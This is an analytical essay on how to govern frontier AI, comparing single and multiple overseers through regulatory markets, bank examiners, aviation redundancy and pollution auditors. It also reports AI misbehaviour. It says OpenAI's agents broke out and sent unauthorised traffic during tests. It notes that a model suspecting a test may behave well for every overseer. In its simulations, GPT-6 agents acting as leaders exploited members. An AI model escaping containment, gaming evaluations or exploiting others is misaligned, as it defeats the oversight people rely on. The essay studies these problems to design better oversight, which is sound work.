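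The heads of AI companies also asked for international action, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them as pleading with the UN to set controls. But at the Security Council, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue requested cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, none of which requires a body with final authority. On 9 November, governments, researchers and leading companies made a similar pledge to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and pass on warnings when something serious went wrong (Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*).

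Supporters of a strong international regulator therefore face the choice between breadth and depth that Cihon and colleagues described. The 20 countries behind the September call could bind themselves to strict rules, but most leading developers are based elsewhere. Rules that the United States and China would both accept today would probably be weak. Attitudes could change quickly after a disaster. Chesterman observes that the League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war.

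A national regulator in the United States is the more practical proposal because it would cover most of the leading developers and would not need any foreign government's consent. But it would have no authority over a Chinese company, so it would only partly address the argument that one careless developer can harm everyone.

Even a treaty that both powers signed might not cover their most sensitive systems. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects countries to cooperate on standards for commercial AI while secretly developing AI for defence and intelligence. Similarly, nuclear inspectors can check civilian power stations in a country that has nuclear weapons, if it lets them in, but not its warheads.

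## What is the case for many overseers?

A regulator that licenses an AI model before release can't know everything the model will do once millions of people are using it. Hospitals, law firms and schools will discover much of that behavior first. The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, argues from this that many institutions should oversee AI.

### Knowledge from practice

Suppose an AI model reads cancer scans well but misses tumours in patients who have had surgery. Oncologists would discover this by using the model and seeing what happened to their patients. A central regulator could not have looked it up before release, because nobody knew it yet. The Cosmos Institute concludes that "governance must go where the knowledge is", and wants professional bodies, universities and open-source communities to govern AI in their own fields.

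Some of these institutions can act without a new law. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on tools its members consider unsafe. An insurer can charge doctors more for malpractice cover if they ignore professional norms, and a hospital can refuse to buy products that don't meet them. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) makes the related argument that a principle such as fairness may be the same everywhere, but a useful test of a medical system differs from a useful test of a telephone network, and each industry already has a regulator that understands its systems.

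One reader of the Cosmos Institute's essay pointed out a weakness in the comparison with Ostrom's farmers. Farmers who make a bad rule about water lose part of their own harvest. Taxi drivers who declare self-driving cars unsafe may only be protecting their jobs, while passengers bear the consequences. A profession could also be too lenient, for example by approving a program that saves doctors time but makes errors that patients can't detect. The institute itself makes a similar objection to activists who want affected communities to govern AI, since the people who turn up to meetings are rarely typical of everyone affected. Patients usually have even less say in a medical association than affected people have in those meetings.

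The Cosmos Institute also accepts that professional bodies can't undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies. It thinks states must help protect model weights from theft and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This is a large concession, because these dangers are among the main reasons people want a single regulator.

For such dangers, the best-informed people often work for the developer. OpenAI's agents broke out during internal training and tests, where no doctor or lawyer could have seen them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If oversight belonged to whoever knew most, frontier developers would oversee themselves. The argument from knowledge therefore supports divided oversight of how people use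 AI much better than of how companies build it.

### Learning from different rules

Late in her career, Elinor Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions in parallel instead of waiting for a global treaty. Each could try its own approach, and the others could copy what worked. The Cosmos Institute applies this reasoning to AI. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, also draws on Ostrom and favours polycentric AI governance, partly because rules can adapt to local conditions.

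American rules on reporting AI incidents show why such experiments are appealing and why they are difficult. New York's deadline will be much shorter than California's, so after a few years officials could check whether it brought earlier warnings or just half-finished reports. But the same companies operate in both states, and a developer that has to write a report for New York within three days may well send it to California at the same time. The two states would then get the same results from different rules. Officials would learn more if the rules applied to different companies or models, but that is hard to arrange with so few leading developers.

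Another advantage of many overseers is that one can start before the others agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues compared 50 older ways of controlling powerful people and systems, from football referees to automatic halts on stock exchanges. Almost every one began when a single party adopted a single rule. Banking supervision, for instance, began by agreement among the banks, and laws later made it binding. However, we mostly remember the rules that spread. A rule that one company adopted and dropped two years later is unlikely to be among the 50, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how often a rule that starts small will spread.

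Experiments also burden companies that have to follow all the rules at once. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards worldwide. They report that companies are unsure which of these to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. Like the Cosmos Institute, they cite Ostrom in support of networked governance, but they want governments to make their rules overlap deliberately, for instance by adopting the same standards. Greater overlap, however, leaves less to learn from comparing the rules.

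Some experiments are also too dangerous to run. A legislature can shorten a reporting deadline that turns out to be too long, but if a lenient release rule lets a developer publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, nobody can take the weights back. A common minimum standard would limit this risk and still let overseers try stricter rules.

### Harder to capture

The Cosmos Institute hopes that with many overseers, AI companies would have to "satisfy many masters rather than capturing one regulator". The *Federalist Papers*, written in the 1780s to defend the new American constitution, also proposed dividing power, so that ambitious officials would restrain each other. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a similar federal design for AI, though they say it presupposes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

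Whether more overseers make capture harder depends on how many of them a developer needs to satisfy. Capturing one of five overseers gains the developer little if all five must approve a model, but if approval from any one is enough, the developer needs to find only one weak overseer.

Each professional body in the Cosmos Institute's plan controls access only to its own field, so these bodies don't quite fit either case. A developer that fails to convince doctors loses hospitals as customers, but it can still sell to law firms and train its next model. If hospitals bring in 5 percent of its income, the doctors' refusal may persuade it to fix the medical product but will hardly change how it handles an experimental model in its own data centre.

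### Private overseers that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal for many overseers, which is to create a market for them. It develops an idea the two first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as safety into detailed requirements that keep up with AI. Industry has more of this skill, they say, but if it writes the standards, private companies end up making choices that voters should make through their governments. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry would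 have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which one, and switch later.

The private regulator could write rules, inspect the company and collect fines. It could also invent better tools, such as software that searches a fleet's driving data for early signs of danger. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would check their results and could suspend or revoke their licences, which is meant to keep them from competing by being lenient.

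Checking results is easiest when accidents are common. With thousands of crashes a year, a government could soon see whether one regulator's cars crashed more than another's. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a good overseer would let a disastrous model through once in 100 years on average, and a bad one once in 20 years. The chance of a clean record over ten years is 90 percent for the good overseer and 60 percent for the bad one, so their records would not clearly differ until after a disaster had happened.

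To address the risk of biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose requiring developers to hire a licensed company to attack their models and see whether the models could help someone make a weapon. Government experts would judge whether the company's methods justified high confidence that the model could withstand the strongest known attacks. This is more practical than waiting for a biological attack, but the government would need people who can tell a good test from a poor one, and the shortage of such people was a reason for creating the market. The experts might still need less skill, or at least less time, to judge a few testing companies than to test every model themselves.

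Such a market also depends on a strong central authority. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators that compete for AI companies' business, and assumes one government sets their incentives and can force every company to use at least one. So the proposal has many inspectors, but in each country a single body decides what they must achieve and who may inspect. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work in several countries, with a licence from each. Governments could recognise each other's tests without agreeing on every goal.

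### What legislatures have passed

American states have begun to adopt weaker versions of the idea under the name "independent verification organisations". California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law takes effect in January 2027, but a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose the organisations. No developer has to hire one, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that does may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

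Under an earlier version of the law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models and could have withdrawn the certificates. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Without the presumption, developers have less reason to pay for verification, but also less reason to seek out the most lenient verifier, whose certificate would have protected them in court as well as any other.

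The governor signed a second law, AB 1405, at the same time. It requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from doing certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it thought a separate Californian system could fragment regulation further.

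Illinois already has a stronger rule. A law its governor signed in July requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Other states have been more cautious. According to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes verification organisations, Virginia passed a law in April that only orders a study of them, and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot programme.

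In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft that would require large developers to use such organisations. Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026) describes this requirement as the centrepiece of the draft. A discussion draft is published for comment and has no legal force. None of these measures creates the full market that Hadfield and Clark described, in which private regulators set binding requirements and lose their licences if they miss the government's targets.

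### How large can an accountable group be?

Supporters of competition assume that an overseer will behave well if people can leave it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues built a mathematical model of when the threat of leaving works. In their model, people form groups to share a fixed cost, and each group's leader can exploit the members for private gain.

Suppose someone who stays alone loses 100 per round, and a group splits that loss equally. In a group of ten, each person loses 10, but everyone except the leader also gives up control over decisions, which is as bad as losing another 80. Their total loss is 90, so they do better than they would alone. Five is the smallest group that leaves these members no worse off than alone, since each loses 20 + 80 = 100. In a group of four, the total is 105, so nobody has a reason to join as a follower.

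There is also a maximum group size above which the threat of leaving no longer keeps the leader honest. Suppose the leader can gain 5 by exploiting one member for one round. The member has a 50 percent chance of noticing and leaving for good. The game has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round, so on average nine more rounds follow the current one.

If a member leaves a group of ten, the remaining nine each pay 11.11 instead of 10. The leader loses 1.11 per round for an average of nine rounds, or 10 in all. Since the member leaves only half the time, the expected loss is 5, exactly what the leader gains by exploiting the member. In a group of 11, the expected loss is only about 4.1, so the leader comes out ahead by exploiting the member. In a group of five, the expected loss is 22.5, well above the gain of 5.

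Large groups thus share costs better, but their leaders have less to lose when one member leaves. With these numbers, an accountable group must have between five and ten people, so 30 people would need three to six such groups. One leader for all 30 would save the most money but would have no reason to fear one member leaving.

The result depends on how quickly people can leave. If members have to stay for five rounds before they can go, the leader can exploit a member for up to five rounds, for an expected gain of about 20.5, and the punishment comes later, if the game lasts that long. The largest group in which the threat of punishment can keep the leader honest then falls to four people. Groups need at least five people to be worth joining, so no group worth joining can keep its leader honest.

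Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't rule out larger groups or claim that their leaders always misbehave. Audits, legal penalties or members leaving together could each make a larger group accountable. The model also assumes that the leader can't replace a member who leaves, and their tests showed that this assumption matters a great deal.

### What AI agents did

The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. In five, all the agents began in one group under a single leader, and in the other five they began independently. The costs and gains differed from those above, so accountable groups were expected to have three to seven members. Agents that a leader had exploited always left at the next chance, which came at most five rounds later.

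Several groups of that size existed at once in 117 of the 200 recorded periods. But this count includes groups whose leaders exploited their members. After the first period, leaders exploited members 53 percent of the time in the simulations that started with one leader, and 42 percent of the time in the others. Groups repeatedly grew beyond seven members, lost people and formed again, and some reached 14.

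Forming groups saved money overall, but when the agents started independently, leaders captured 92 percent of the savings. When the agents started under one leader, leaders captured 104 percent, so the members together ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed alone. Having several competing groups did not ensure that ordinary members benefited.

Part of the reason is that leaders could replace the members they lost. An agent that left a group could often rejoin later, because it had a 50 percent chance of regaining that option before each later choice of group. The researchers also gave 1,988 of the leaders' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol began exploiting members in 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly mentioned that others would soon replace those who left, while Luna's mostly mentioned the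 lasting harm of losing members. Such explanations don't necessarily reveal what caused a decision, but both considerations matter in the mathematical model.

Ten simulations with AI agents illustrate that a right to leave is a weak check if the leader can easily replace whoever leaves. By the same logic, a medical body with thousands of members would lose little if one dissatisfied doctor left. We can't infer from these simulations how human regulators would behave.

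### Who can leave?

In the delegation model, the members who can leave are also the people a bad leader would harm. In AI oversight, these are often different people. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the developer chooses the overseer and can switch to another, while the people a dangerous model might injure can do neither. Competition would then make overseers responsive to developers. Developers want cheap, quick tests, which can be good for everyone, but they may also want tests that are easy to pass.

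The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. An overseer with 20 equal clients loses 5 percent of its income when one leaves. If six developers divided their business equally among three overseers, each overseer would have two clients and would lose half its income if one took offense and left. Small groups give members power over their leader in the model, but in AI oversight they would give developers power over the overseers that are supposed to restrain them.

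Credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis is a cautionary example. Banks paid rating agencies to assess the mortgage securities they were selling, and could switch to another agency. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed. The conflict of interest was not the only cause, because the agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market.

Hadfield and Clark answer that an overseer also has to satisfy the government to keep its licence. This would work if the government could detect leniency before a disaster and was willing to revoke a licence. California's ban on payments that depend on the result removes the crudest form of influence, but a developer that dislikes a verifier's report can still hire another verifier next time. METR and the other assessors inside AI companies face a similar problem, because their access depends on the developers'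 consent.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking whether a developer pays its outside checkers or can give them orders, and what the checkers can do when they disagree with the developer. In their view, most outsiders today can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. An overseer that a developer can't dismiss or ignore would be in a much stronger position.

A government could arrange this by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the overseers itself. Developers could appeal against a decision but couldn't choose who made it. Overseers would no longer compete for clients, but they could still try different methods, and the government could compare their findings. However, one public body would decide who oversees whom, and the overseers might then be as reluctant to offend that body as they had been to offend the developers.

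## Do several overseers catch more than one?

Suppose a government assigns three overseers to every frontier model, and each misses 20 percent of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, meaning that one overseer's miss doesn't make another's more likely, all three will miss the same dangerous model only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A single overseer would have to miss 25 times fewer dangerous models to do as well.

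Now suppose that half of each overseer's misses have a shared cause, such as a faulty test that all three use. This cause makes all three miss together 10 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, each overseer independently misses about 11 percent, which keeps its total miss rate at 20 percent. A second overseer lowers the chance that all of them miss from 20 percent to about 11, and a third lowers it to 10.1, but adding more cannot bring it below 10.

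### The case for duplication

Engineers call a part redundant if another part can do its work when it fails. The mathematician John von Neumann brought the idea into modern engineering in 1956 because he wanted to build a dependable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. As Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*, his solution was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them gave.

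The political scientist Martin Landau applied this to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau had been on an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Administrative reformers were trying to remove this kind of redundancy from public agencies. At the Pentagon, for example, planners tried to replace duplicate projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, with a single best design, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022).

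Landau objected that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The same figures illustrate this. A lone overseer has no other overseer's judgement to compare with its own. Three independent overseers would disagree about 48 percent of dangerous models, and each disagreement would reveal a mistake before the model did any harm. If half of the misses were shared, they would disagree about only 27 percent.

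### How backups fail together

Aviation depends on redundancy more than almost any other industry, and its accidents show that simply multiplying failure probabilities leaves out causes that disable every backup at once. In 1982 volcanic ash clogged and stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, which engineers had thought practically impossible. The engines restarted at a lower altitude. In 1989 an exploding engine on a DC-10 disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. The guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when a number was too big for it to handle, and its identical backup did the same a few milliseconds later.

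AI overseers could fail together in similar ways. Assessors who run the same tests resemble Ariane's two computers. If they can see only what the developer shows them, they will all miss whatever it withholds. They also hire from the same small pool of experts, who may share blind spots. Downer describes a three-engined Lockheed airliner that lost several engines because the same mechanics had serviced all three and forgotten the oil seals on each. And a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for every overseer.

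To prevent the mechanics' mistake, airlines require different people to do the same maintenance job on each engine before a twin-engined aircraft flies far out over an ocean. Engineers also give redundant parts different designs, sometimes by keeping the design teams apart. Experiments suggest that different designs make systems safer than identical copies would, but less safe than if the parts failed independently. Teams with the same training tend to solve a problem in similar ways when they are given the same description of it.

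A stronger method is to give each overseer different information. Navy navigators similarly compare a satellite position with bearings taken from landmarks, because few problems would throw both off by the same amount. For AI, one overseer could try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model, another could study its internal workings, and a third could examine records of what it did in ordinary use. A model that behaved well only during tests might fool the first overseer but not the third.

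It would be hard to find out how independent such overseers really were. Downer notes that when simultaneous failures are very rare, no laboratory can run enough tests to measure how often they happen. Aviation regulators get around this by requiring new aircraft to resemble old ones whose safety record they know, but new AI models have no comparable record.

Extra parts can also introduce new dangers. In an example from Downer, each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and a single working engine is enough to fly. The chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because there are more engines that can explode. Boeing argued on similar grounds, with very different numbers, that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

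With AI, the corresponding danger is theft. Suppose each overseer that receives a copy of a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of letting someone steal it, and that theft is as harmful as release. A third independent overseer is worth that risk because it cuts the chance that everyone misses the danger from 4 percent to 0.8 percent. A fourth would cut it only to 0.16 percent, a reduction smaller than the added risk of theft. If half of each overseer's misses were shared by all the others, even the third would add about as much risk as it removed.

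### Who has to say yes

The analysis so far applies when every overseer must approve a release, so that a dangerous model gets through only if all of them miss the danger. Other rules give very different results. The table assumes that each overseer misses 20 percent of dangerous models and, independently of the others, wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models that pass, if misses are independent | Dangerous models that pass, if half of misses are shared | Safe models blocked |
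|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three may approve | 49% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 10% | 27% |

Three overseers are much worse than one if a developer needs approval from only one of them. A developer that had to accept the first overseer's answer would get a dangerous model through 20 percent of the time. If it could try a second overseer after a refusal, the figure would rise to 36 percent, and with a third it would reach 49 percent. Regulator shopping is therefore dangerous even when every overseer is honest and equally strict.

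Requiring all three overseers to approve is far safer if their misses are independent, but it blocks more than a quarter of safe models. Suppose five models in every 100 are dangerous. Moving from a two-thirds majority to unanimity would then block about 48 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stopped. That may be justified if the dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but not if it could only give poor legal advice. When half of the misses are shared, unanimity lets through 10 percent of dangerous models, compared with 13 percent under a two-thirds majority, and still blocks nine times as many safe ones. Giving every overseer a veto therefore helps most when they are likely to notice different things.

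One compromise is to let any overseer pause a release and have a separate panel decide whether to lift the pause. If the panel wrongly upheld one in ten of the pauses on safe models, only 2.7 percent of safe models would stay blocked. But if it wrongly lifted 20 percent of the pauses on dangerous models, 21 percent of dangerous models would get through, slightly more than with a single overseer. The panel would have to be much better than the overseers, which is possible, since it would have their evidence. If it missed only 2 percent, about 3 percent of dangerous models would get through. Engineers have the same difficulty with the devices that switch an aircraft from a failed part to its backup, some of which "just have to work correctly", according to a report to America's aviation regulator that Downer quotes.

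### The unilateralist's curse

The rule that any one approval is enough is an example of a more general problem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each judges the action separately. If the action is harmful, only one person has to overestimate its value for the harm to happen, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

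In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a person wrongly thinks the action is worthwhile when the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

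One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became one of the country's worst pests.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block an action. If a good action has a true value of +1 and four people can each veto it, it fails about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues give UN Security Council vetoes as an example, although some of those reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes.

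They propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their evidence, deferring to the group, or setting a higher bar for action. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54, instead of above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. An overseer could follow this advice only if it knew how many others the developer might approach, and it would learn even more from knowing that one of them had already refused. A public record of refusals would help with both.

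A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. This is a serious objection to applying the principle to every new idea. The record may look this way because most actions people take alone are good, and a rule that makes action easy does little damage when harmful actions are rare. In the table, the most permissive rule blocks hardly any safe models. But if a model's release can't be undone, one bad approval could outweigh the benefit of many good ones.

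### Guards who rely on each other

The arithmetic also assumes that adding an overseer doesn't change how the others work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) criticises earlier research on duplicate agencies for treating their behaviour as fixed, even though agencies can choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the politicians who set them up.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. Adding guards raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. Guards may also take less care because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels better protected may take greater risks.

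In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards stop 84 percent of attacks, three stop 83 percent, five stop 56 percent and six stop none. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this collapse results from assuming that each new guard lowers effectiveness by the same number of points. If each one instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, five guards stop about 92 percent of attacks, and the share stopped never falls to zero however many guards are added.

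Neither set of numbers comes from measurements. Bunn thought the second more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, which would make little sense if half a dozen guards made each other useless. A larger force can also do things a small one can't, such as making sure nobody handles the most sensitive jobs alone.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three mechanisms into a simulation. Security rose and then fell as the guard force grew, because some guards might be traitors. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the system more exposed to traitors. Since the simulation started from Sagan's assumptions, it shows that they are consistent with his warning, but not that real guards behave this way.

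AI overseers would have to shirk severely to cancel the whole benefit of having several. If three overseers relied on each other so much that each missed 40 percent of dangers instead of 20, only 6.4 percent would get past all three. If each missed 60 percent, 22 percent would get past all three, slightly more than the 20 percent a single careful overseer would miss.

Overconfident developers are a greater worry. Suppose a company tests its models less thoroughly because three overseers will check them, and so submits a larger number of dangerous models. If the overseers' misses are independent, the company would have to submit 25 times as many dangerous models before the public was worse off than with one overseer and a careful company. If half of their misses are shared, twice as many would be enough. According to Downer, NASA made a similar error before the Challenger disaster. It knew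 that the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters were faulty, but was reassured because each had a backup.

### Banks with two examiners

Two overseers can also read the same rule differently. When Boeing applied for approval of its 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on keeping backup wiring separate. The Europeans interpreted the word "segregation" more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process. Boeing then had two versions of the aircraft, one for each regulator, so the stricter reading did not protect everyone.

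American banking provides better evidence on whether such differences are systematic. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since a 1994 law meant to reduce red tape, the two have generally taken turns examining healthy banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that the FDIC was examining 4,193 state-chartered banks and the Federal Reserve 826.

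*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this schedule as a natural experiment. It compares how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The comparison is fair because the calendar decided who examined the bank next, whatever state the bank was in. Comparing different banks under strict and lenient supervisors would be misleading, since weak banks may seek out lenient ones.

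Examiners rate banks from 1, the soundest, to 5. Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse when federal examiners took their turn, then partly recovered when state examiners took over. The gap was widest in ratings of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital during federal turns, and some began to adjust their accounts in the six months before the federal examiners arrived.

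The state examiners seem to have been protecting their local economies. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half. States that spent more of their budget on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were closer to the federal standard. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient in the hope of jobs at banks. Examiners were stricter in states where more of them went on to work in finance. An AI company's home state or country could put similar pressure on an AI regulator.

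Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, which suggests that federal examiners weren't simply too strict. A bank with a one-standard-deviation larger gap between its past state and federal ratings was 40 percent more likely to be in severe distress later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove leniency caused the distress, and that an economy with no troubled banks might be taking too little risk. But they found no sign that banks lent less under federal supervision.

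The most useful comparison for AI is between examining together and taking turns. Before the rotation began, both supervisors oversaw the banks at the same time. Afterwards, ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. When two overseers alternate, the second doesn't add a check to the first one's decision, and may undo it. We can't conclude from this that two examiners together were better than one strict one, because the rotation also halved the number of federal examinations, and a federal examiner who came alone every year might have done just as well.

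The rotation covered only banks with one of the two best ratings at their last examination, so the results may not apply to banks already in trouble. A later paper, *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), uses the greater leniency of state examiners to study how early scrutiny affected banks in the 2008 financial crisis.

### Banks that changed regulators

The rotation prevented a bank from choosing its next examiner, but a bank could still choose a different kind of charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, became a savings institution, which put it under a new federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Before the switch, one of its federal regulators had increased scrutiny of its property appraisals, and another disliked some of its riskier mortgages.

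The same office supervised Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The FDIC was also involved, and the two agencies clashed. A congressional investigation largely blamed the failure on delayed action caused by their inconsistent oversight. The case is awkward for both sides of the argument about AI. A second overseer did not save the bank, but the office in charge was a national regulator, which shows that such regulators are not always strict.

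Agarwal and colleagues found that relatively few banks in their sample changed charters or moved, and that banks were no more likely to do so under one kind of examiner than the other. But large banks can change regulators more easily, because switching costs about the same for a bank of any size. Frontier AI developers are more like Countrywide than a small-town bank in this respect.

### Who chooses the auditor

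A developer that can't change regulators may still be able to choose its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, to measure their pollution. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the legal limit. The true figure was 59 percent, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit.

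Even if every plant in the 7 percent was over the limit, the auditors missed 88 percent of the plants that broke it. Hiring more auditors would have helped little. Three auditors with that record would together still have missed 68 percent of violators if their mistakes had been independent. Their mistakes would not have been independent, because all three would have wanted the plant to hire them again.

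Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. In one group, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central fund, so the auditors no longer depended on the plants for work. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors later earned more for accurate reports. The researchers found that these auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were exceeding the pollution limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

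The auditors' pay, their assignment and the repeat measurements all changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also helped that the regulator wanted the reform. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but no instrument measures the true danger of an AI model, so in AI oversight it would be harder to tell a dishonest report from an honest mistake.

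### When another overseer is worth having

A government whose one competent AI overseer misses 20 percent of dangerous models could spend more money on improving that overseer until it misses only 10 percent, or on hiring a second one with similar staff and tests and requiring both to approve each release. If half of each overseer's misses came from shared blind spots and the rest were independent, the two together would miss 11 percent. That is slightly less safe than improving the first overseer, and it would probably block more safe models too. If all their misses were independent, they would together miss only 4 percent. The government should therefore choose a second overseer that looks at different evidence, even if it is somewhat less skilled. An independent overseer that missed 40 percent of dangerous models would still lower the joint figure to 8 percent.

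The Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the second overseer. The bank study suggests that this overseer's findings should stand until someone answers them, rather than lapse when the next examiner arrives. The developer must also be unable to substitute the second overseer's approval for the first's. If it could, a larger share of dangerous models would get through, however good the second overseer's tests were.

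The government could also check whether the two overseers notice different things. Bunn recommended using mock attacks on nuclear sites to learn how guard forces of different sizes perform. Similarly, a government could plant a dangerous behaviour in some of the models it gives both overseers, without telling them which ones. Suppose each overseer missed 20 of 100 planted dangers. If their misses were unrelated, about four dangers should get past both. If 15 did, the second overseer would be adding very little, and the government would know this before a real danger got past them both.

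## Which tasks of AI oversight meet the conditions for shared governance?

Even if two overseers notice different dangers in a model, they can do nothing about a similar model that a developer releases in another country. Elinor Ostrom faced a similar problem when she moved from studying villages to studying the climate and the oceans, and she did not assume that what worked for irrigation would work there.

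### Ostrom on global problems

In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues called the lessons from local resources encouraging but gave six reasons why global resources would be harder to manage. More people have to agree, and they differ more in wealth and culture. The problems affect one another, as when a climate policy harms wildlife. Change comes faster, which makes past lessons less useful. Treaties bind only the governments that accept them, so any government can hold out for special terms. Finally, people who ruined a local pasture could often move to another, but people who ruin a global resource have nowhere else to go.

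In one respect, frontier AI is easier to govern than the climate, because a few companies build the models while billions of people burn fuel. Ostrom and colleagues argued that when communities each try their own rules, any one of them is as likely to make a mistake as before, but a disaster for the whole region becomes much less likely. This is one of the best arguments for having many centres of governance, but the speed of change weakens it, as does having only one planet to experiment on.

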